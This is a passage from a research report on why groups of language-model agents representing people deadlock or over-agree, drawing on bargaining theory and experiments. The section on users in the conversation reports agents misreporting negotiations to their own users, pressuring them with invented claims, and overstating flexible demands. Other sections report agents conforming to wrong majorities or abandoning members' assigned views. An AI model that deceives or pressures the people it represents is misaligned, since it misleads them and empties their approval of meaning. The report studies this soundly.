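where m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group supports the first option and 40% the second, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then joins the majority 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 77% of the time.

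The formula also shows why size matters. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option. In a group of N agents, the expected number of strays is therefore about Ne^(−2β), which is below one only if

β > ½ ln N

This requires a β of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so beyond some size the group almost never becomes unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

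These limits are far above the sizes at which groups in other experiments had trouble agreeing, but the task was much easier than settling on a number from 0 to 50. It had only two options, and because the agents chose one at a time, two who disagreed could not switch to each other's position simultaneously and still disagree.

The same tendency could be harmful when agents represent people. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were right every time on their own, but began to give wrong answers after seeing other participants choose the wrong line. An agent that conforms this readily would help its group agree, but it might abandon the wishes of the member it represents as soon as it was outnumbered.

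### Telling coordination failure from conflict

These experiments show that agents can deadlock even when no one would lose by agreeing, especially if the models are weak or the procedure makes everyone move at the same time. Some of the deadlocks in *MIND* may therefore also have been failures to coordinate that had little to do with the travellers' conflicting preferences.

Difficulty coordinating seems unlikely to explain most of these deadlocks. *MIND*'s agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, which agreed on a shared value in 99% of the tests by Grötschla and colleagues, in networks at least as large as *MIND*'s biggest groups. *MIND*'s procedure also makes coordination easier, because the group considers one proposal at a time and each agent only has to say yes or no. Yet groups of four in the plain debate deadlocked on 35.5% of items. Conflicting preferences, and the agents' instructions for handling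 them, are a much more plausible cause. Kikuta's tour meetings fit this explanation, since all the three-person groups with similar wishes reached consensus, even with a small model.

A direct test would be to run the same negotiation twice, once with members who have their real preferences and once with members who don't care about the outcome, keeping the model, number of rounds and passing threshold the same. Any deadlocks among the indifferent members would be coordination failures, which a better model, more rounds or a simple tie-breaking rule could remove without making anyone worse off. The additional deadlocks among members with real preferences would come from conflict. A tie-breaking rule could end those too, but at least one member would get a worse outcome than they wanted.

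## Checks against real people

Most of the agents described so far acted for invented people, so nobody could check their decisions against what real people wanted. A few studies allow some form of that check. Agents based on real people's answers usually agreed with one another more often than the people had. Many people who used their own agents were fairly satisfied, but on the one public platform studied, users rarely corrected what their agents said.

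### Replaying real discussions

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reran 100 recorded group discussions with agents. The discussions come from DeliData, a public collection of online chats in which small groups worked on a logic puzzle, the Wason card task. Each group saw four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. For this rule, the answer is every vowel and every odd number, because only those cards could break it. Before the discussion, 11% of the people answered correctly, and 33% did afterwards.

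Shao created one agent for each person and gave it the cards, the rule and the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agent did not see the correct answer, the other people's choices or anything from the original chat. In the main version, Shao instructed each agent to reason from its assigned answer and defend it, and repeated that answer in the instructions on every turn. Without these instructions, the agents could have agreed simply because current models are much better than people at the puzzle.

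On each turn, an agent could write a message or pass. The discussion ended when the agents had all held the same answer for two rounds, when they all passed, or after 25 messages. Every agent then gave a final answer. Shao ran each group three times in both the chat and reasoning modes of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A group reached full consensus if all its final answers were identical, correct or not.

| How the people's answers count | Groups | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
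|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice | 100 | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Only final answers that people submitted | 98 | 52.0% | 86.0% | 95.9% |
| Only groups in which every member posted | 45 | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The human figure more than doubles from the first row to the second because the two measures treat people who dropped out of the discussion differently. Some people stopped taking part, and about a fifth never posted. The first measure uses their last recorded choice, which may date from before the discussion, so one silent member can make a group count as divided even if everyone who took part agreed. The second measure ignores anyone who did not submit a final answer.

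Nearly every agent spoke, and all of them had to give a final answer, so comparing them with the 24% figure is unfair. The other two rows are fairer comparisons and give nearly identical results. Agents reached consensus more often than people did, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. For the 45 groups in which everyone posted, the 95% confidence intervals are 19 to 49 points for chat mode and 30 to 59 for reasoning mode. Shao adopted these two measures after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance, which used the first measure, showed even larger gaps.

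These groups did not have to agree, so a divided group was not in deadlock. If the rules had required a unanimous answer and nobody had behaved differently, 49% of the human groups in which everyone posted would have deadlocked, compared with 15% of the agent groups in chat mode and 4% in reasoning mode. Predictions based on the agents would have underestimated the human deadlock rate by a factor of 3 to 11.

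A low deadlock rate may therefore mean that agents are giving up positions their members would have kept. Only 35% of agents in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode ended with the answer they were given. Many of these changes were improvements, since the share of correct answers rose to 58% and 85% respectively. A person might be glad for an agent to correct their logic, but less glad for it to give up their choice of restaurant as easily.

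Consensus was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which disguised the classic puzzle, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed. But 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12% with the original cards.

Several checks suggest that no single detail of the design produced the high consensus rate. Running every discussion to its full length made little difference, with rates of 87% and 100%. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, agreed in 65.7% of groups on the first measure, a smaller but still large excess over people. DeepSeek's agents agreed almost every time when they were not told to defend their answers. Even with that instruction, which is nearly the opposite of *MIND*'s instructions to yield, the agents agreed much more often than people.

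Agents in the two modes seem to have reached consensus for different reasons. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so these agents were mostly influencing one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, and all of the remaining consensus was on the correct answer, so those agents could largely solve the original puzzle alone.

### Questions without a right answer

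A group has a good reason to converge when solving a logic puzzle, but not when choosing between a beach and a museum. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents agreed less than the students had. The students' discussion had narrowed the gap in opinion between those with and without experience of job hunting, but in two of the three versions tested, the agents narrowed it by only about a third as much. This is very weak evidence because the discussion involved only 20 students in five groups.

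A much larger comparison found that agents agreed too much on questions of opinion as well. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,832 people in groups of four to discuss controversial statements, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person chatted with the other three in turn and privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after. The researchers then gave agents the participants' demographic details, first ratings and reasons, and had the agents repeat the discussions.

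In the main test of 132 groups, the spread of the members' four private ratings (their standard deviation) fell by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 among agents using Llama 3.1 8B. One person thought throughout that the mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy, but the corresponding agent announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Training the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on human discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, close to the human figure, so developers can correct the problem at least partly. The model is small and old, and newer ones may behave differently. Agents also don't always agree too readily, since the simulated jurors almost never reached a verdict.

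### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Real people decided how much to leave to an AI in the three-player chip game run by Zhu and colleagues, in which players earn money by swapping coloured chips for ones they value more. Each player makes three offers per game. All 243 people played three games, each with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An **adviser** recommends a move, which the player can use, change or ignore.
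- A **coach** comments on a move that the player has already drafted.
- A **delegate** makes the move itself, and the player cannot veto it.

Players could decline the help on any turn, and the other players could not see who was using it. Afterwards, players said which form of help they would choose if they played again. The table compares their answers with the groups' gains, measured as a share of the largest possible gain.

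| | Would choose it again | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 21.4% | 53.7% |
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15.2% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 62.1% |

Access to an adviser or a coach had no detectable effect on gains. Access to a delegate raised the group's gain by 8.4 points, or 2.8 points for the average player. The group result was statistically significant before correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10), and the individual result was not significant. The figure for games without AI also comes from an earlier experiment with different people. The evidence that delegates helped is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

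If the benefit is real, people may have preferred the adviser because they wanted to stay in charge. "I still have full control," one player wrote. The instructions left out that the AI traded better than most people, and few players could have noticed an average gain of 2.8 points. Some of the benefit may also have gone to other players, which would give each person less reason to give up control by delegating. In games with delegates, people who never used one to make an offer gained slightly more than those who did (21.8% against 20.1% of the possible total), though they may have been better traders.

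Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to a "human filter". In adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI recommendation were worth $3.20 to the two partners together, compared with $2.68 for trades that players proposed unaided. But players asked for a recommendation on only 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the recommendations they received. With a coach, only 31% changed their offer after reading the feedback.

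This can't be the whole explanation, because AI-assisted trades were almost as numerous and valuable in adviser games as in delegate games, where they averaged $3.29. The larger difference was in unaided trades, which averaged $3.11 in delegate games. Delegates' offers may have encouraged other players to make better ones, or the players who chose to act alone may have been different. The AI also took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider an adviser's suggestion.

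Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a short period. Users could then block deals they would not accept, but only if they noticed them in time.

### Representatives that work unattended

Few users pay that much attention on Habermolt, a public website where agents debate political, social and ethical questions for their users. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a written profile. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those it thinks the profile covers well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. If the user sends it to a particular debate, it first interviews them about the topic.

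Any agent in a debate can propose a joint statement, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The website picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. But sometimes every statement loses to another. Suppose nine agents prefer statement A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of wins, and the strength of a chain is the number of votes behind its weakest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 votes for C over A. A also beats B, because the 6 votes for A over B are more than the strength of the chain from B through C to A, which is 5. A is therefore the winner.

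This procedure avoids deadlock because it doesn't require consent. Any set of rankings produces a winner unless there is a tie, and the winner doesn't have to pass a threshold. The result can therefore be a statement that many members would have voted against. Debates have no rounds or automatic end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the website places it in the middle of everyone else's rankings and recalculates the winner. The statement stays there until their agents next update those rankings.

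Habermolt users can edit their profile and anything their agent has written or ranked. A weekly email shows them the recent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, but their agents' views do not seem to have been very individual. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote unattended averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who ask for one may already hold more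 unusual views.

In one of the few corrections, a user softened a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Another user complained about an opinion written in expert prose: "I don't even know what this is saying." Correcting the profile changes what the agent writes in future but not its earlier opinions in similar debates, so users have more to find and fix as the agent does more for them.

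Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with statements a single model wrote from the same opinions. Across ten debates, two language models judged which statement better fitted each user's profile and opinion. One favoured Habermolt's in 62% of the clear-cut cases and the other in 93%. But the winning statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice, and vague statements are easier to agree with. The users did not judge the statements, so it is unknown how many would have endorsed them.

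### How people rate being represented

In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked the people represented how satisfied they were. The 746 participants helped divide a budget between four AI safety priorities, using three procedures. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and took their place, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

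People generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The other four members of each group were always agents for invented people, so the ratings don't show how satisfied people would be after a conflict with one another. They also don't show whether participants would have voted for the budget, which a separate agent drafted.

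Participants' preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them and 15.4 after they had taken part themselves. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, but an agent that faithfully defends what its member said in an interview could still be defending a view the member no longer holds.

Anthis and colleagues originally planned to have agents write policies in ordinary prose. In 1,000 trial discussions for invented people, the agents agreed so readily that each discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. In almost 6,000 budget discussions, again for invented people, agents had more influence on the result when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A member with a brief and agreeable agent would therefore tend to get less.

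### When the user is in the conversation

Having agents consult the people they represent before accepting a deal seems like a safeguard. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the agents in 11,200 negotiations with eight models. The seven games, which included selling a bicycle and dividing camping supplies, each had two parties, and a language model played the user. The results may therefore not carry over to larger groups or to real people.

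In the version without a user, the agent's instructions contained all the user's preferences. In the other versions, the agent could ask its user questions and needed the user's approval for the final deal.

| | Change in payout | Agent misled or pressured its own user |
|---|---|---|
| User always leaves the decision to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| User gives guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
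| User takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Agents with an active user bargained harder and got better deals, but they also became less honest, most often by giving their user a false or incomplete account of the negotiation. For example, one agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. If an agent obtains a member's approval in this way, that approval is weak evidence that the deal is acceptable.

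The share of negotiations in which agents misled or pressured users ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This behavior did not lead to higher payouts, so it looks more like a failure than a strategy.

Agents with an active user also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand more often, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9% without a user. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". If several agents did this in a group that needed unanimity, they could deadlock even though their members would have accepted a compromise. The users in Pan and colleagues' study could not see the messages between the agents. Showing members these messages would help them notice both false reports and invented demands.

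## Why a third and fourth party make agreement harder

In the plain debate that *MIND* used as its baseline, deadlock rose from about one item in nine with two agents to more than one in three with four. Bargaining theory gives several reasons to expect this. Fewer options suit everyone in a larger group. Members can gain more by hiding what they want, and each has less reason to trust the others to let a proposal pass. Turn-taking rules can also cause deadlocks among three agents that could not occur between two. Each reason depends on conditions that some groups of agents don't meet.

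### Fewer options that suit everyone

Suppose a group chooses among K options, and each member finds each option acceptable with probability a, independently of the other members and options. All n members accept a given option with probability aⁿ, so at least one objects to it with probability 1 − aⁿ. The chance that every option meets an objection is

(1 − aⁿ)^K

The table uses five options and a = 1/2. In the last column, members have similar tastes. Half the options are popular, and each member accepts a popular option 80% of the time and an unpopular one 20% of the time.

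| Members | A given option suits everyone | No option suits everyone | No option suits everyone, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 13% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 72% | 32% |

A group of four that allows one dissent is less likely to deadlock than two members who must both agree. Of the 16 equally likely patterns of yes and no, five have at least three yeses, so an option fails with probability 11/16. All five options fail with probability (11/16)⁵, or about 15%.

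More options also help. To keep the risk at 24%, three members would need about 11 options and four would need about 22. Deciding two five-option items together gives 25 combinations, which is one advantage of negotiating over packages. This advantage is smaller than the count suggests, because a member who dislikes one restaurant price may reject every combination that includes it.

The effect of an extra member depends on what that member wants, as it did with the governor and the union in the Aberdeen dispute. If two members accept exactly opposite options, no option suits both, so a third member can't make agreement any harder.

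Shrinking overlap does not by itself explain the pattern in *MIND*, where apparently only groups of four could pass a proposal over one dissent. On the same assumptions, the chance that no option could pass would be 24% for groups of two, 51% for groups of three and 15% for groups of four, so groups of four should have deadlocked least. To match the baseline's actual deadlock rates with five options, members would have to find 60% of options acceptable in groups of two, 67% in groups of three and only 41% in groups of four. Either the groups of four were much harder to please, or they often failed to find options that could have passed.

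A group that is short of time runs a real risk of not finding a workable option. If a group of two tests three of its five options, picked at random, all three fail 42% of the time. This rises to 67% for a group of three and 82% for a group of four that needs unanimity.

### Private wishes and shared costs

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows how badly the Coase theorem can fail when people keep their wishes to themselves. The theorem predicts that people who can bargain freely will make any change that benefits the group overall, because those who gain can compensate those who lose.

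Suppose a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent, and each member privately knows what a yes would be worth to them. If these values are independent of one another, then under mild further conditions, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that a yes would be best for the group as a whole.

An example made up for this report shows why. Some friends are thinking of hiring a guide who charges £4 per person. Each friend values the tour at between £0 and £10, with every value equally likely, and only that friend knows the figure. The tour is worthwhile for the group if the average value is above £4.

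If the friends split the cost equally, each of them agrees with probability 0.6, and all n agree with probability 0.6ⁿ. They could do better by charging more to those who value the tour more. But each friend would then have a reason to understate its value, so an honest scheme has to let people keep part of their gain. For values spread evenly from £0 to £10, the most that a scheme can raise is the average of

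2v − 10

per person, where v is a friend's value and the average covers all the groups that take the tour. The scheme pays for the guide only if this comes to at least £4, which requires an average value of £7 among those groups. In a large group, the average value is nearly always close to £5. The tour is then almost certainly worthwhile, but the friends can almost never pay for it.

| Friends | Tour is worthwhile | Everyone agrees to an equal share | Tour goes ahead under the best possible scheme | Best possible scheme if the guide charges £8 in total |
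|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% | 29% | 51% |
| 4 | 75% | 13% | 21% | 57% |

In the last column, where the guide charges a fixed total, agreement becomes more likely as friends join because each one brings more money without adding to the bill. Hellwig (2003) proves more generally that if the costs and benefits of a shared good don't depend on the number of participants, and the ideal amount has an upper limit, the amount a group can achieve approaches the ideal as the group grows.

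The pessimistic result also requires that the members pay for the project themselves, with no outsider to cover a shortfall, and that they can't exclude anyone from the benefits. If the guide could turn away people who didn't pay, each friend could decide whether to buy a place.

This theory is a poor explanation for the deadlocks in *MIND*, because the simulated travellers could not pay one another and their agents had no instructions to understate or exaggerate. The theory matters more for people who use agents to divide a bill. Agents that always reported their members' true values would solve the problem, but each member could then save money by switching to an agent that lied.

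### When refusing has its own reward

In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), van Elteren and Kleshnina study groups that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it. Members can also stand aside, letting a proposal pass without supporting it. One result concerns a member who wants the proposal to pass but would also gain something by vetoing it.

Let b be the member's gain if the proposal passes and s the gain from casting a veto, with s smaller than b. There are N members, and this member believes that each of the others will hold back from a veto with probability q, independently. All N − 1 of them hold back with probability q^(N−1), so standing aside is worth bq^(N−1) on average. A veto is worth s for certain. Standing aside is therefore at least as good only if

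q ≥ (s/b)^(1/(N−1))

If a veto is worth half as much as passage, the threshold rises quickly with group size:

| Members | Confidence needed in each other member | Value of passage needed if q is only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 times the value of a veto |
| 3 | 0.71 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.79 | 8 times |

With 29 members, passage would have to be worth about 270 million times as much as a veto if each member thought every other member was equally likely to veto or hold back. Van Elteren and Kleshnina point out that communication or shared expectations can change this. Members will all hold back, and the proposal will pass, if they expect one another to do so, but the same members will all veto if they expect vetoes.

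The threshold also assumes that a member receives s only by personally casting a veto, as a politician might gain credit with voters for opposing a treaty. But everyone receives an ordinary fallback after a failed vote, however they voted. If the fallback is worth f, a veto gives f for certain, and a yes gives b or f, depending on the others. Whenever b is larger than f, a yes is therefore at least as good as a veto, regardless of the member's confidence in the others. Ali's voters, who accepted every gain, were in this situation.

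Agents could still face the harder version if their members judged them by how firmly they negotiated. An agent that expected the vote to fail anyway would then do best to vote no on the record.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also show that the member least willing to accept a demand sets the limit on what can pass. Suppose each member who can veto has a limit equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The lowest limit averages 33 with two such members, 25 with three and 20 with four. A proposer who knows the limits can still get an agreement by asking for less, so larger groups may reach weaker agreements rather than none.

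Under the Antarctic Treaty, one objection can block a decision. In 2022, every member of the treaty's environmental committee except China supported special protection for emperor penguins, so the committee could not proceed. In 2025, China helped propose a revised plan for a single penguin colony, and it passed. More generally, 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements led to an adopted text at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones. Smaller demands may be part of the reason revisions did better, but many revisions came from scheduled reviews, and new proposals often passed later.

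The paper also tests simple learning programs, not language models, that started with no knowledge of the game and learned from their payoffs. Of 72 groups that began with two members, seven learned to pass at least 90% of proposals consistently. None of the 72 groups of twelve did. This fits the idea that large groups find it harder to build confidence, but so few successes are only weak evidence of how large the effect is.

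### When a yes does not count as a concession

Turn-taking rules can produce a deadlock even when every agent is willing to concede. MiCRO is a simple negotiating program that ranks all possible deals from best to worst for its own side and offers the best one first. It moves down the list only if the other side has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make.

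Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the program to three agents. On each turn, an agent either accepts the latest offer or makes another, and a deal needs everyone's acceptance. The researchers made MiCRO keep pace with whichever other agent had made the fewest offers. If it followed the one that had made the most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third conceded nothing and benefited from their concessions.

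This protects MiCRO from exploitation but can trap it. Suppose agents A and C have each made five different offers, and B has made four:

1. A is ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer.
2. B is due to make a fifth offer, but it likes A's offer better than its own next one, so it accepts.
3. C rejects A's offer. C is also ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer of its own.

B's acceptance does not count as an offer, so B has still made only four offers. A and C keep waiting for B to concede, and if B keeps accepting the offers that A repeats, this can continue until time runs out. This can't happen with two agents, because B's acceptance would have ended the negotiation. With a fourth agent, the negotiation can also get stuck when two agents accept another's offer and the remaining one refuses it.

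The fix is to count every deal an agent has offered or accepted. B's total then rises to five, and A and C start conceding again.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the repaired program, MiCRO, against three past winners of a negotiation competition in ten three-party scenarios. MiCRO had the highest average score, 81.4 out of 100, and reached agreement in 92.6% of its negotiations. An older winner, Atlas3, reached agreement in 99.0% but had the lowest average score, 75.8. The experiments did not include the unrepaired version, so it is unclear how often agents would fall into the trap in practice.

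*MIND*'s agents could not run into this problem, because a failed vote sent the proposal back to the proposer. But people might well tell a language-model agent to concede only when the others do. With three or more parties, the agent would need to treat a yes vote as a concession. Keeping notes on everyone's concessions, as some agents did in the rulemaking talks, might help.

### What people do in larger groups

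Experiments with people show that individual behaviour can offset much of the arithmetic effect of adding parties. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015), groups of three or seven students divided a sum of money under majority or unanimity rule. Every player proposed a division, all of them voted on every proposal, and a random draw decided which proposal counted. If it failed, the sum shrank by half and the group tried again. The 101 participants each played 15 games.

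The table covers the first round of each game. The last row gives the share proposers requested for themselves, as a multiple of an equal share.

| | Majority, 3 people | Majority, 7 people | Unanimity, 3 people | Unanimity, 7 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 88% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Yes votes from the other players | 67% | 59% | 84% | 91% |
| Proposer's own share | 1.21 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.28 |

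Under unanimity, a proposer needs two other votes in a group of three and six in a group of seven, yet the share of proposals that passed was only 7 percentage points lower in groups of seven. If each voter had independently said yes 84% of the time, 71% of proposals would have passed in groups of three and 35% in groups of seven. People in the larger groups said yes more often, and they tended to vote the same way, presumably because a fair proposal pleases everyone.

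Under unanimity rule, 57% of voters in groups of three accepted offers below an equal share, compared with 75% in groups of seven, although Miller and Vanberg had expected voters in larger groups to be tougher. Proposers became greedier in larger groups under both rules, which helps explain why those groups failed more often under majority rule. Group size alone would not predict the extra failures, because if each voter had said yes 67% of the time, about nine in ten proposals would have passed at either size.

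In the experiment, unanimity lowered the passage rate by 14 points in groups of three and 8 points in groups of seven. This does not support Buchanan and Tullock's prediction that unanimity would make agreement especially hard in larger groups. However, only two sessions tested each combination of size and rule, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

A failed proposal in these games caused a delay and rarely settled the outcome. The same is true of Tremewan and Vanberg's groups of three, in which people could propose and accept divisions of the money at any time. The sum shrank by 10% every ten seconds. Under unanimity, 46% of games took longer than ten seconds, compared with 25% under majority. Delays cost the groups an average of 15% of the money under unanimity and 4% under majority.

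Yet only one of the 420 games ended without an agreement, and in that game one player never clicked at all. If the games had stopped after 20 seconds and nobody had hurried, about 34% of the unanimity games and 7% of the majority games would have counted as deadlocks. A deadlock rate therefore depends as much on the time limit as on the group. Most unanimity games also had an obvious solution, an equal three-way split, and 90% of them ended that way, whereas a choice between a cheap restaurant and an expensive one has no such solution.

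### Two growth curves for *MIND*

Do and colleagues write that the complexity of conflicting interests "grows exponentially" with the number of participants. Their deadlock rates can be compared with two simpler possibilities. In the first, every pair of members has the same independent risk r of an irreconcilable conflict, and any such conflict causes deadlock. A group of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives a deadlock rate of

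1 − (1 − r)^(n(n−1)/2)

In the second, each member after the first adds one independent risk:

1 − (1 − r)^(n−1)

Going from two members to four therefore raises the number of risks from one to six in the first model and from one to three in the second. The table shows each model's predictions with r set to match the two-agent rate exactly, and with r set to minimize the squared error across all three sizes.

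| Deadlock rate (%) | Baseline: 2 agents | 3 | 4 | MIND: 2 agents | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10.8 | 17.3 | 35.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Risk per pair, matched to two agents | 10.8 | 29.0 | 49.6 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 21.2 |
| Risk per added member, matched to two agents | 10.8 | 20.4 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Risk per pair, best overall fit | 7.0 | 19.4 | 35.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
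| Risk per added member, best overall fit | 11.8 | 22.2 | 31.4 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

MIND's results look more like a risk per added member than a risk per pair, whether r is set to match the two-agent rate or to fit all three group sizes. The baseline's results also look more like a risk per added member when r matches the two-agent rate, but more like a risk per pair when r fits all three sizes.

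Sampling error alone is large enough to hide the difference between the two models. If each group size had 67 independent cases, as assumed earlier, the true deadlock rate for two agents could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. For groups of four, that range implies a deadlock rate of 19% to 70% if each pair carries the same risk, and 10% to 45% if each added member does. The observed 35.5% falls within both ranges. Neither model accounts for the easier passing threshold at four agents.

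Larger groups would make it much easier to tell the models apart. Extended to eight agents, the best overall fits for the baseline give a deadlock rate of 87% if each pair adds a risk and 58% if each added member does. A useful test would require unanimity at every group size, hold the number of contested items constant and try several round limits.
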